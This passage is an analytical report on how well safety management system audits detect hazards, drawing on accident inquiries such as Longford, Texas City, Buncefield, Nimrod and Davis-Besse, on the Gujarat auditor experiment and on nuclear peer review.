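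In *Is it time, in the process industry, to question the limits of audits?* (2012), Le Coze and Dupré object more fundamentally that SMS audits concentrate on formal structures and miss the interactions between technology, people and organisations that lead to disasters. They also cite the argument that the background failings found after accidents exist in any organisation, successful or not. If so, an auditor who finds such failings has learned little about how likely an accident is. Le Coze and Dupré base their case on theory, other people's research and their own fieldwork, not on a comparison of audit scores with accidents. Their case is a good reason to distrust a single multiplier for a whole site, but a weaker objection to checking whether a particular switch works.

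The depot can avoid much of the guesswork when a barrier is easy to test. If it has 25 tanks and tests each switch monthly, it will have 300 results in a year. If no test finds a failure, and each test covers the whole path from switch to valve, the failure rate is probably below 1 in 100. This is much better evidence than an auditor's opinion of the maintenance department. For barriers that are hard to test, such as an operator's response to an emergency, analysts can at least try several values of d. If the tank is acceptable at one plausible value and unacceptable at another, they should report that instead of a single frequency.

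### Studies of accident rates with and without an SMS

Regulators required safety management systems before anyone had shown that they reduce accidents. Thomas describes the early systems as collections of common-sense practices, and notes that Australia's aviation regulator published an appendix on the benefits of these systems without citing any scientific evidence. Hollinger and colleagues list fewer injuries and lower insurance premiums among the benefits organisations have reported, but give no figures.

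In an earlier review, *The Effectiveness of Occupational Health and Safety Management Systems*, Robson, Clarke and colleagues looked at systems for preventing injuries at work. According to Thomas, they found only 13 suitable papers among more than 4,000 and concluded that the evidence was insufficient to recommend for or against such systems.

Thomas searched seven databases for studies published between 1980 and 2012 and kept 37 of the 2,009 articles he found. Only 14 concerned systems meant to prevent rare major accidents. None was about railways, although Australian rail operators had to have an SMS. About half of the 37 studies compared groups of organisations, and most of the others were one-off surveys. Eighteen studies measured safety only by people's own reports. This is a serious weakness because an employee who likes the company may rate both its management and its safety highly,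 which creates a correlation even if neither affects the other.

Bottani, Monica and Vignali (2009) compared Italian manufacturers with and without an SMS. Those with one averaged 7.03 accidents a year, against 15.05 for the others. Two other comparisons, one of paint manufacturers in Taiwan and one of chemical companies in India, also found fewer accidents at companies with a certified SMS.

The SMS may not have caused the difference of half. Companies choose whether to adopt an SMS, and those that do may already have better managers, newer equipment or more money. The Italian figures are also accidents per year, not per worker, so differences in company size could account for some of the gap. Comparing the same company before and after it adopts an SMS avoids some of these problems but creates others. For example, if a company adopts an SMS after an unusually bad year, the next year will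 probably be better even without it.

A randomised trial would deal with most of this confounding. Thomas found one, in which LaMontagne and colleagues (2004) tested a programme to improve safety management at 15 American manufacturing sites. It improved aspects of safety management, such as worker involvement, but the researchers did not report whether it reduced injuries. Regulators could learn more by introducing a new SMS requirement in stages and choosing by lottery which companies go first. EASA instead gave every design company the same deadline. Even with a lottery, regulators could measure the effect only on frequent events, such as injuries or leaks, because studying major accidents would take too many plant-years.

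Thomas's conclusions are not entirely consistent. In his summary for the industry, he writes that an SMS "does appear to reduce accidents and improve safety in high-risk industries". In the discussion, he writes that even the most recent research is not adequate to determine whether an SMS is effective, especially against rare major accidents. The second statement fits his evidence better, because only four of the studies with objective measures concerned major hazards, and their results were inconsistent.

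### Having a system and using it well

Most of these comparisons treat an SMS as something a company either has or lacks. A company whose system exists only on paper would count as having one, which could make a useful system look worthless on average. Rosenthal and colleagues (2006) found that accidents in high-risk industries had fallen less than expected after companies introduced safety management systems. They reported that most practitioners blamed companies for failing to adopt *effective* systems. The practitioners may be right, but people could explain away almost any disappointing result like this. To test the explanation, researchers would have to rate how well each system works first and count the accidents afterwards.

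Studies of how well companies manage safety differ on which practices matter. In Thai construction, accident investigations, site inspections, control of subcontractors and safety incentives were associated with fewer accidents. Among American manufacturers, the important practices seemed to be identifying hazards, tracking whether the company had dealt with them, and health promotion. Mearns, Whitaker and Flin (2003) also found health promotion, along with management commitment, associated with lower accident rates on British offshore installations. Advice on diet or blood pressure probably doesn't prevent many accidents on an oil platform. It is more likely that companies that offer it also take more care over other things. Almost any practice in these studies could likewise be a sign of a careful company rather than a cause of fewer accidents.

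Hale and colleagues (2010) came closer to studying whether people use a system by comparing attempts to improve safety at Dutch companies. They found that the more successful attempts encouraged constructive discussion between workers and line managers, and strengthened monitoring and learning. The energy that senior managers and safety coordinators put in also seemed to matter, and an auditor would struggle to find any of these factors in a manual.

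Thomas suggests that the effort put into the whole system may matter more than any particular component. That is plausible, but small studies using different measures would probably give conflicting results about the components even if some were much more important than others. Larger samples may not settle the question either, since audits of 1,240 Ontario firms did not show that scores predicted later injury claims.

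More recently, Mooren (2018) compared the management practices of truck operators that had few crashes with those of operators that had more. This tells us more about the quality of a system than checking whether a company has one. But because the study grouped operators by their crash records, it cannot easily establish whether good practices prevented crashes or whether easier routes led to fewer crashes and left operators more time for good practices.

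The ATSB has since returned to the question for airlines with its *Safety study into the limitations in the application of safety management systems* (2025), which followed several accident investigations that found significant problems in how operators had implemented and used their systems. The study was still under way in June 2026. It aims to document common deficiencies, so it should help evaluators decide where to look, but it is not designed to measure how many accidents an SMS prevents.

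## Audits that missed what later caused accidents

Researchers have struggled to show that sites with better audit scores have fewer accidents. Accident inquiries offer a different kind of evidence, because investigators can compare what an assessor concluded before an accident with what they found afterwards. Four especially useful cases, each with an earlier assessment of the safety arrangements, are the explosions at the Longford gas plant in 1998 and at the Texas City refinery and the Buncefield depot in 2005, and the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in 2006.

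### Longford: a good report six months before the explosion

Esso's plant at Longford, in Victoria, Australia, processed gas from offshore wells. Gas Plant 1, the oldest of its three gas plants, relied on circulating hot oil to heat some of its vessels. On the morning of 25 September 1998, the oil pumps stopped and operators could not restart them. A heat exchanger that normally ran at about 100°C cooled to as low as −48°C, which made its steel brittle. When staff got hot oil flowing again around midday, the exchanger cracked open and released a cloud of vapour, which caught fire.

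An external team assessed Esso's safety management system in March and April 1998, months before the explosion and fire at Longford that September. According to *Longford Royal Commission into the Explosion and Fire on 25 September 1998* (Clarke, 2000), the system had 11 elements and about 140 manuals and documents. Clarke's firm gave the Commission technical advice. The team concluded that Esso had successfully applied the system and that managers were closely involved in it.

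The Royal Commission heard 53 days of testimony, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Commission blames Esso for Longford disaster*. It found that no training programme had covered the loss of the oil flow. The operating manual in the control room had no procedure for it, no instructions for shutting down or starting up the plant, and no safe temperatures for the exchanger that failed. The people working on a leak nearby had more than 200 years' combined experience at Longford, but none recognised the danger.

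The team's favourable conclusion was about the "operating" stage, but Gas Plant 1 had gaps at the "present" stage. The Commission reasoned back from the accident that the team's method must have been flawed, and Esso disputed some of the Commission's findings. But checking whether a manual contains a shutdown procedure does not require hindsight.

An assessor who knew nothing about brittle steel could also have found that Esso had skipped a hazard and operability study (HAZOP) it considered necessary, by comparing its budgets with the list of completed studies. In a HAZOP, a team works through a plant section by section and asks what would happen if, for example, the flow stopped or the temperature fell. Esso did these studies for its other two gas plants in 1994 and for its crude oil plant in 1995. It planned one for Gas Plant 1 in 1995 and budgeted for it every year until 1998, but never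 did it. No witness gave the Commission a satisfactory reason.

Esso had carried out a different assessment of Gas Plant 1 in 1994. The assessors concentrated on broken equipment and operator error, and did not consider what would happen if the plant became too cold, which is how the accident started. They noticed that the emergency shutdown system could not isolate most of the vessels inside the plant from one another, but apparently nobody acted on this. This weakness made the accident much worse. After the explosion, fuel from other parts of the site fed the fire, which took 53 hours to put out.

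The Longford gas plant went dangerously cold on 28 August 1998, four weeks before the explosion, and nobody investigated. Clarke notes that the plant had a system for reporting near misses but that staff generally did not use it to report process upsets. The audit team visited in April, before the August event, but could have asked why a large gas plant had so few reports of equipment running too hot, too cold or too full.

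Esso's management of change had a similar gap. In 1992 the company moved its plant engineers to Melbourne, about two hours' drive away, without first assessing the risks, according to the Victorian Coroner's *Inquest into the deaths of Peter Brubeck Wilson and John Francis Lowery*. A manager told the Commission that the move was irrelevant, partly because a data link let the engineers monitor the plant remotely. The link carried only about 30% of Gas Plant 1's instrument readings. The rest were on paper charts, which operators threw away after use.

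An audit's criticisms may be softened or lost before they reach the people who could act on them. Hopkins told reporters outside the hearings that Esso's general manager had summarised a major audit of Longford as "basically everything's OK". Hopkins thought bad news had disappeared as each level of management condensed what it heard from below. Esso's spokesman objected that Hopkins was relying on transcripts of other people's evidence. An evaluator can check for this problem by comparing the auditors' full report with the summary the board received.

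### Texas City: managers already had the warnings

On 23 March 2005, operators restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a distillation tower with flammable liquid. The gauge showed the liquid level falling while it was rising, and a separate high-level alarm did not sound. Liquid poured out of a vent stack and ignited, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

BP then set up an independent panel, chaired by former US Secretary of State James Baker, to review how its five American refineries prevented fires, explosions and toxic releases. Allford quotes the panel's criticism that BP's audits concentrated on legal compliance and on checking that the required management systems were in place. BP did not appear to use them to find out whether the systems delivered the safety performance it wanted, or how its sites compared with the best in the industry. Such audits stop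 at the "present" stage, or a little beyond it where the law requires records. But the panel was describing BP's audit programme as a whole and did not investigate the cause of the explosion.

The US Chemical Safety Board did investigate the cause of the Texas City refinery explosion, and its account makes the accident look quite different from Longford. In January 2005, two months before the explosion, consultants who had surveyed the workforce reported that workers had an exceptional fear of a catastrophic accident. The Board concluded that numerous surveys, studies and audits had identified deep-seated safety problems, but that managers at all levels had typically responded with "too little, too late". More thorough auditing would have added to the warnings that managers were already failing to act on.

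The trade magazine HSM's *Why safety audits fail* gives two more examples. Five years before the Piper Alpha fire, an audit had raised the problem of leaving the platform's fire pumps on manual control. The pumps were on manual on the night of the fire, and staff could not reach the controls to start them. In 2016 a New Jersey Transit train crash killed one person and injured 114. Federal auditors had already called for emergency tools and working fire extinguishers on board, but the railway had not provided them. The second example is weaker because a missing extinguisher can make the aftermath of a crash worse but does not cause the crash.

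HSM adds that the action tables in old audit reports often have empty columns for responsibilities, deadlines and sign-off. An evaluator can therefore run a simple test by taking the last audit's five most serious recommendations and checking in person whether anyone has carried them out. A company that has acted on none of them is unlikely to act on the next report.

### Buncefield: nobody asked whether the system was any good

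The official report criticised the Buncefield auditors for checking only whether a system was in place. By that account, they covered only the "present" stage and left out suitability, operation and effectiveness.

Going one stage further would probably have exposed some of the faults. An auditor testing for suitability could have compared the shift handover form with a plan of the depot and noticed that two pipelines were missing from the form.

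Allford lists several things that the official report also gave priority over auditing: a clear understanding throughout the organisation of the major risks and the equipment that controls them, systems and a culture for detecting warning signals, and enough time and resources for safety. A better audit might not have saved the depot, because staff there were already overstretched and it is hard to see who would have dealt with a long list of findings.

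### Nimrod: an assessment that its own reviewer had not read

On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that escaped fuel had most probably ignited on a very hot air duct. The fuel system and the duct had shared a compartment for decades.

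The aircraft's safety case should have caught this. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, prepared it between 2002 and 2005 for the Ministry of Defence, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The parties accepted it as showing that the aircraft was acceptably safe. Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified", and that QinetiQ had endorsed the work without reading BAE's reports. He thought a proper safety case would have been the best opportunity to prevent the accident.

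The four stages apply only roughly here because a safety case is not an audit of an SMS. This one was meant to show that the design and its risk controls were suitable, but much of the analysis needed to support that conclusion was missing. The Ministry had a document, and that seems to have satisfied people who should have asked what was in it.

Haddon-Cave also found a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who believe this will see a safety case as paperwork to finish and will have little reason to look hard for hazards. In a speech to the oil industry, published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary as *"Piper 25" Oil & Gas UK Conference*, he added "a questioning culture" to the four kinds of culture that safety specialists usually recommend.

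### Where the evidence was visible

For each favourable conclusion, the table shows the stage it implied and an early stage at which an assessor could have found a serious gap. For Texas City, the second column refers to BP's compliance audits, not the surveys that contained warnings.

| Accident | Stage implied by the favourable conclusion | Where a gap was visible |
|---|---|---|
| Longford | Operating | Present: the manual had no shutdown procedure |
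| Texas City | Present | Operating: in earlier start-ups, operators had often filled the tower above the range of its gauge |
| Buncefield | Present | Suitable: the handover form covered one pipeline out of three |
| Nimrod | Suitable | Present: many hazards had no completed analysis |

Inquiries often criticise auditors for looking at paperwork instead of the plant, and that criticism is fair for Texas City and Buncefield. At Longford and in the Nimrod safety case, however, the paperwork itself was incomplete, and a careful reader could have seen this from the documents alone. Assessors still have to review the documents properly before they move on to interviews and site visits.

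### What investigators say about audits

Four famous cases may not be typical. Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024), in *How audits fail according to accident investigations*, reviewed 44 major accident reports to find out what investigators mean when they criticise the quality of an audit. They looked for counterfactual statements, in which an investigator describes something that could have happened but did not, such as "a competent audit would have revealed the missing procedure". From these statements they worked out how investigators think an audit should function, then identified nine ways audits had fallen short.

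They sorted the nine into four groups:

- Auditors misjudged how serious a threat was, so the organisation did not understand it accurately.
- Auditors did not deal adequately with known problems that were getting worse, so nobody acted in time.
- People were confused about the purpose and scope of the audit, which made problems harder to manage.
- Auditors did not concentrate on critical hazards. They put paperwork ahead of operations, or they missed a threat while praising the organisation's performance.

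The researchers call the last of these "failing silently", and Longford is a clear case. It is probably the most dangerous kind of failure, because praise gives managers a reason to stop looking for problems, whereas they have at least some reason to doubt a confused or trivial audit.

The nine failures are a useful list of things to check, but they do not show how often audits fail in each way, because the sample contains only accidents and the data are investigators' opinions about what an audit should have done. The consultancy Adaptive Capacity Labs objects to counterfactual reasoning in general, arguing that an investigator who concentrates on what people did not do will neglect why their actions made sense to them at the time. This objection has some force against the 44 reports, but less against Hutchinson and colleagues, who were studying the investigators' reasoning and did not have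 to agree with it.

In a companion study, *Audit masquerade*, the same three researchers examined audits, which they describe in the subtitle as providing "comfort rather than treatment" for serious safety problems. Hutchinson said on the podcast *The Safety of Work* that he had become disillusioned with the amount of safety work he had to do because it wasn't helping. He also described audits as highly political, with vested power and conflicting interests.

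Studies of auditors' recommendations avoid some of the problems with inquiries because researchers can read audit reports without waiting for an accident. But counting the recommendations about documents can also mislead. Most coding schemes would classify both "Add a shutdown procedure to the operating manual" and "Correct the version number on the cover" as paperwork, although the first might have saved two lives at Longford. Researchers would need to judge what each recommendation would have changed on the plant, which is much harder than sorting them into documents and equipment.

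### Why auditors end up with the paperwork

The accounting scholar Michael Power offered the best-known explanation in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditors cannot observe a whole organisation, so they need something they can inspect in a few days, such as a policy, a register or a signed form. Organisations learn to produce these things, and the formal system grows because it can be audited, whether or not anyone has shown that it works. Le Coze and Dupré quote Power's argument that auditors have to insulate themselves from an organisation's complexity to produce a "certificate of comfort".

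Power's theory resembles Meyer and Rowan's account of decoupling, but he gives auditors a more active role because he thinks inspection helps create the formal structure.

Clarke reports the criticism that the safety management system at Longford had become an end in itself, so that people took improving the system to mean improving safety. The Commission had the impression that administering the system had become an activity of its own, separate from operations in the field. According to Oil & Gas Journal, the Commission also called the system repetitive, circular and impenetrable.

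Still, Power's examples came from finance, medicine and the environment, not from high-hazard plants. Around the same time, Chaplin and Hale studied a petrochemical company that used the International Safety Rating System, the commercial audit that had performed poorly in South African mines. According to Le Coze and Dupré, Chaplin and Hale were fairly positive about the value of audits. But they warned that the method suited organisations used to paperwork, and would be less likely to work in small ones or in those that constantly have to improvise. This criticism is narrower than Power's, and it could be tested by checking whether the same audit is less informative at a small fishing company than at a refinery, as it should be if they are right.

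The Norwegian researcher Kristine Størkersen uses the word "auditism", the name of an imaginary disease, for the condition in which the idea of being audited shapes how people organise, do and talk about their work. In her account, managers turn skilled work into standard tasks that someone can tick off. These tasks become separate from the real work, and the crew has to keep up with both.

Her examples come mainly from interviews in shipping and fish farming. Some shipping companies buy a generic SMS with a guarantee that it will satisfy auditors, then find that many of its procedures do not fit their vessels. The captain of a cargo ship compared answering auditors to giving the answers "our parents want to hear", which keeps the crew out of trouble. Another captain complained that signing forms took up time he should have spent being a good sailor. On some ships the captain handles all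 the paperwork so that the crew can do their jobs. An auditor would find those ships' records in good order, but the records would mostly reflect how diligently the captain does paperwork.

The interviews are convincing evidence that auditism exists, but they cannot show how common it is or whether ships with more of it have more accidents. Størkersen says that audits and management systems have many benefits that she does not discuss.

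According to Allford's summary, "Weighing the pig never made it heavier", a 2011 paper on Australian safety auditing by Verna Blewett and Valerie O'Keeffe, criticised paperwork for its own sake, the scoring of audits, and auditors who lacked independence or competence. Allford adds that scores become contentious when a site's or an individual's rewards depend on them. Who pays the auditor also matters. In 2001, an Australian government commission complained that audit tools were one-size-fits-all and could not assess the preconditions of a good system, such as senior managers' commitment.

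Some audits miss problems simply because auditors have ordinary human biases. Allford describes two. With frequency bias, an auditor concentrates on questions that have exposed weaknesses at other sites. With selectivity bias, an auditor notices what is loud, bright or recent and overlooks less conspicuous evidence. For example, an auditor may notice a leaking flange but not that a HAZOP was never carried out. Major hazards can also get too little time. Two-thirds of the companies in Allford's survey covered them within general audits of safety, health and the environment, which also have to cover topics such as ladders and recycling.

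### Whether less documentation would help

Størkersen suggests that trust in professional judgement could replace some auditing. Longford better supports the usual reply, that documentation makes good practice repeatable. The staff around the leak were highly experienced, but most had never dealt with a plant that had gone cold in this way. According to the judge who sentenced Esso, only one man on the site understood the danger. He was a maintenance fitter who had learned about cold metal in the Navy, and he left the area just before the explosion. The Victorian Coroner's finding quotes the judge's account of him at length.

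An earlier version of the plant's operating instructions included a step that would have prevented the accident by isolating part of the oil system from the cold liquid flowing into it. Somebody removed the step when Esso standardised its procedures. The old version had not explained what the step was for, so whoever edited the document had no way to tell that it was critical.

The evidence supports the claim that auditors give too much weight to documents. Two of the four inquiries describe this, and the Longford Commission complained of a system divorced from the work. But documents still matter to safety. Operators at Longford needed one page explaining what to do when the oil stopped flowing and why, and 140 manuals and documents did not provide it.

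Størkersen also suggests that inspectors use the engine logs, electronic voyage plans and satellite navigation data that ships already produce, in place of forms that the crew fills in by hand. This avoids the choice between trust and paperwork, and the data are harder to stage for an auditor. But they cover only what the sensors measure, and sensors can be wrong, as one was at Texas City.

### Confidence from a test that could not fail

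A weak audit can do harm if managers believe the result. Rae and Alexander, in *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety*, describe safety activities that give people unwarranted assurance. They call this "probative blindness", from "probative", the legal term for evidence that helps to prove something. They argue that it appears in daily safety work as well as in hindsight, when accidents are investigated.

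A short calculation shows how large the gap between confidence and evidence can be. Suppose that before an audit there is a probability p that a site has a serious weakness. If the weakness exists, the auditors have a probability d of finding it, and they never report one that does not exist. After a clean audit, the probability that the site has the weakness is:

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Take p as 20%. The remaining risk depends almost entirely on d:

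| Chance that the auditors would find the weakness (d) | Probability of the weakness after a clean audit |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 10% | 18% |
| 0% | 20% |

If the auditors could not have found the weakness, a clean result should not change how worried anyone is. Managers who assume that d, the audit's chance of detecting the weakness, is 90% when it is really 10% will believe that the risk is 2.4% when it is 18%. They may then turn down a request for a HAZOP or a new alarm, which would leave the site worse off than if it had not been audited.

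In an online discussion of Hutchinson's work by New Zealand safety practitioners, posted by Bateman, one participant replied that audits are for assurance, not for identifying hazards. Another said that audits test a sample against a standard, usually for compliance, and never determine that an organisation is safe. A third said that their organisation's experience, including a death, supported Hutchinson. The first two replies are a reasonable description of what many auditors are hired to do. But they also imply that a board that has paid only for a compliance check has learned little about whether the site will explode, and so has little basis for confidence.

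Companies rarely know d, but they could estimate it without waiting for an accident. Before an audit, the site's managers could list 20 significant known faults that they have made temporarily safe, and give the list to someone outside the site. If the auditors find four of them, d is roughly 20%. That estimate would probably be too high, since faults that managers have noticed are likely to be easier to find than the ones they have missed. The method would work only if nobody at the site tipped off the auditors.

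### Selection and hindsight

Inquiries are a poor source for estimating how often audits fail, because they begin only after an accident. Suppose 100 sites have a serious weakness, owners fix every weakness that auditors find, and one in 20 of the remaining weak sites has a major accident over the following years. If good auditors find 80 of the weaknesses, 20 weak sites remain and there is one accident. If bad auditors find only 20, 80 weak sites remain and there are four accidents.

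Accident inquiries cannot show how often safety audits fail, because an audit that prevented an accident leaves no inquiry behind. Whether auditors found 80% of the problems or 20%, every inquiry will report that they missed the weakness. Reading 44 inquiries instead of four does not solve this problem. This evidence therefore supports neither the claim that most safety audits fail nor the claim that most of them work.

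Evidence from people who use audits is more favourable but weaker. Hospital boards in the Netherlands regarded internal audits as effective and said the audits helped them identify patient safety problems and change hospital policy. Auditors' interviews and site visits could pick up softer signals, such as poor collaboration or an unsafe culture, but the boards reported that these signals did not appear in the written audit reports. Hopkins said much the same about Longford. A board would also be likely to think well of its audits whether or not they missed serious problems.

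KP3, the British offshore inspection programme, comes closer to providing the evidence needed, because inspectors chose installations without waiting for accidents and then tested equipment. Researchers could compare such results with the companies' own recent audits of the same platforms to calculate how often the auditors had missed a failed valve.

Hindsight is a separate difficulty. Le Coze and Dupré point out that investigators know the outcome and can see the whole sequence of events, while the people involved saw only their own part. On the morning of the accident, the cold exchanger was one of many problems, and a control system was raising an alarm every few minutes about a different part of the plant. The exchanger looks like an obvious warning now that everybody knows it cracked.

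To reduce the effect of hindsight, a reviewer can ask whether an assessor could have found the problem using only the organisation's own standards and the records that existed at the time. An assessor could have found the missing HAZOP at Longford this way, because Esso had decided that it needed one, and could also have found the unfinished hazard entries for the Nimrod. But it would be unfair to blame the Longford team for failing to predict that hot oil would crack that particular exchanger. The two cases still show that assessors can give a favourable report on a system that has large gaps by its own standards, and have done so shortly before fatal accidents.

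Le Coze and Dupré recall that INERIS, the French institute for industrial risk, had investigated an accident in depth. In 2004, the French authorities asked why nobody did this kind of investigation beforehand. Expense is a large part of the answer. The Longford Commission spent 53 days hearing evidence about a single explosion, and no company could examine every vessel that thoroughly. But a company could examine one or two accident scenarios a year this way, as in a deep dive audit. The assessors would not have to guess which questions to ask first; at Longford, the most important one had been listed in Esso's own budget for four years.

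## Who carries out the evaluation and who pays for it

In many evaluations, the people who know most about a site's weaknesses often have the most to lose by reporting them, while outsiders can report more freely but know less. At Longford, for example, somebody at Esso knew about the missing hazard study, but the external team that praised the company's safety management system apparently did not.

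### Five evaluators and what each has to lose

| Evaluator | What they can see | What they know | What they lose by reporting bad news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line managers | The work every day, including night shifts and start-ups | The plant and its shortcuts, but often not how other sites work | Production, budget and perhaps a bonus; the failing may be their own |
| Internal auditors | Almost any record or site, but only during an audit | The company's systems, and less about each plant | The goodwill of the managers who decide their careers |
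| Industry peers | Whatever they can find in a visit of a week or two | The technology, from running a similar plant | Little directly, but the host's staff may review their plant next |
| Hired auditors | Whatever the contract covers | Audit methods, and how other clients do things | The next contract |
| The regulator | Whatever the law lets inspectors demand | The rules and the record of the whole industry | Good relations with the industry, and face if the regulator had approved the plant |

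*Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compares audits in nine industries to work out who should audit advanced AI, and describes similar trade-offs. Internal auditors have the best access but serve private interests. Auditors chosen by the company are flexible but tend to be lenient because they want the company to rehire them. Public bodies are more independent but slower to change their staffing. They did much of the auditing in the riskiest industries, such as aviation, but the researchers did not measure whether this made the audits more effective.

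A company or regulator can change some of these incentives, for example by having internal auditors report to the board. It is usually hard to tell how much difference such changes make, but a randomised experiment has tested this for hired auditors.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its most polluting plants to have outside auditors measure their emissions during three visits a year. Each plant chose its auditor and paid the fee. As safeguards, the scheme required auditors to have relevant degrees and renew their certificates every two years. They could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row and could lose their certificates for false reports.

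Plants, auditors and the regulator agreed that the audit results were unreliable. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (then about $480) for an audit, but a proper one cost roughly 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, so some auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement at 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half of the plants to follow new rules in 2009 and 2010:

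- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically within two weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

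Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with the actual emissions from chimneys and drains under both sets of rules.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
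| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to repeat checks | 19% | 14% |

"Just under" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under the old rules, auditors reported only 7% of plants as over the particulate limit, but 59% were over it in the repeat checks. The new rules made auditors much more honest, though the remaining gap between 39% and 14% suggests that some were still inventing numbers.

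Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported higher pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so the new rules did not work simply by attracting better auditors. Higher pay by itself is also unlikely to explain the change, because the researchers estimated that an auditor who started doing the work properly would spend about 26,000 rupees more per audit, while the fee rose by only 21,000.

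About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules, a 28% reduction according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This makes sense because the regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their power in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

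Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300. The regulator could instead carry out more inspections, but according to a grant summary on Grantome, the same project found these costly because inspectors had to visit and threaten many plants to get a few to clean up.

The regulator approved random assignment of auditors, fixed fees and repeat checks in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the study. J-PAL adds that software now assigns the auditors, so neither auditors nor officials can choose who audits which plant.

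### What Gujarat can show about safety audits

The experiment is strong evidence that the same auditors will report different things depending on who chooses them, who pays them and whether anybody checks their work. It also suggests that certificates and rotation are weak protection if the company still chooses its auditors. But the researchers tested the four changes as a package, so they could not say which ones mattered. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that this change had its own effect. The study also lasted only two years, and the researchers warned that the people doing the repeat checks might eventually collude with the auditors.

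The method is harder to apply to safety audits than to pollution, which a second person can measure again. A rating of "effective" is a judgement, and Dyjack's two experienced auditors often disagreed about such judgements without any motive to lie. If a regulator paid safety auditors for matching a second opinion, it would partly be rewarding chance agreement, and the auditors might stick to cautious, conventional ratings. Repeat checks would work better for facts, such as whether a switch stops the flow or whether a sampled test sheet exists, but the second visit would have to follow quickly because a depot can replace a missing padlock in an afternoon.

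Random assignment also has a drawback, because a new auditor needs time to understand a refinery. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where learning about the client takes a lot of time.

Honest auditors may also miss the problem. Paying the Buncefield auditors from a central pool would not have made them ask better questions. Finally, the plants in Gujarat cleaned up because the regulator could act on bad results. But under SM ICG's rules, an honest report that an airline's processes were ineffective would lead only to an observation.

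### Peer review in nuclear power

American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, on the recommendation of a panel appointed by President Carter, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) followed in 1989, after Chernobyl, and organises reviews across borders. In both organisations' reviews, a team that includes experienced staff from other plants watches the work on site and reports privately to the operator.

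INPO visits each American nuclear plant about every two years and gives it a confidential rating from 1, the best, to 5. It cannot fine a company or close a reactor, but a bad rating has consequences. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees describes annual meetings at which chief executives learned how their plants compared with others. The utilities' mutual insurer also considers the ratings when it sets premiums.

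INPO's influence over managers was clearest at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. INPO had criticised the plant for years without much effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the American regulator, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then sent the company's directors a harsh assessment of its management, and the company's top executives soon left. Rees concluded that INPO's peer pressure depended partly on the possibility that the NRC would intervene.

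Peer evaluators have good reason to be strict, since an accident at one plant could turn the public against all plants. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) credits industry bodies with a key part in improving safety in both aviation and nuclear power. It is hard to know how much of the nuclear improvement came from the industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), though, because the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island.

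Industry bodies can also work against stricter oversight. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling found that the American Petroleum Institute, which wrote many of the oil industry's safety standards, had for years resisted a federal rule requiring offshore operators to have a safety management system. The Commission saw good reasons for industries to police themselves, such as the shortage of experts willing to work for a government salary, but it concluded that self-policing should only supplement government regulation.

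### Davis-Besse: five evaluators and one hole

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio were repairing a cracked nozzle on the lid of the reactor vessel when the nozzle tipped over. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through the crack, and the acid had eaten a hole through more than six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless steel lining, which was not designed to hold back the pressure, was still doing so.

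The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* describes how all five kinds of evaluator had a chance to find the problem earlier. The plant's own staff saw the most. In 2000, people inspecting the lid by video camera were astonished by "mountains" of boric acid, some of it the red-brown colour that indicates corroding steel. Staff washed the lid for a day, but then the cleaning equipment was taken away and the lid went back on the reactor on schedule with acid still on it. Engineers had first proposed cutting larger access holes in 1990 to make the lid much easier to inspect and clean. Managers cancelled that proposal and later deferred the proposal that replaced it at least 11 times.

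The internal auditors relied on paperwork when they praised the "aggressive cleaning" of the lid. They had not looked at the lid, the cleaning or the videotapes.

Outside reviewers noted the plant's long history of leaks but did not connect the symptoms. An owners' group for this type of reactor had warned in 1993 that leaking nozzles could corrode the lid, but never checked whether its members were carrying out the inspections meant to catch this.

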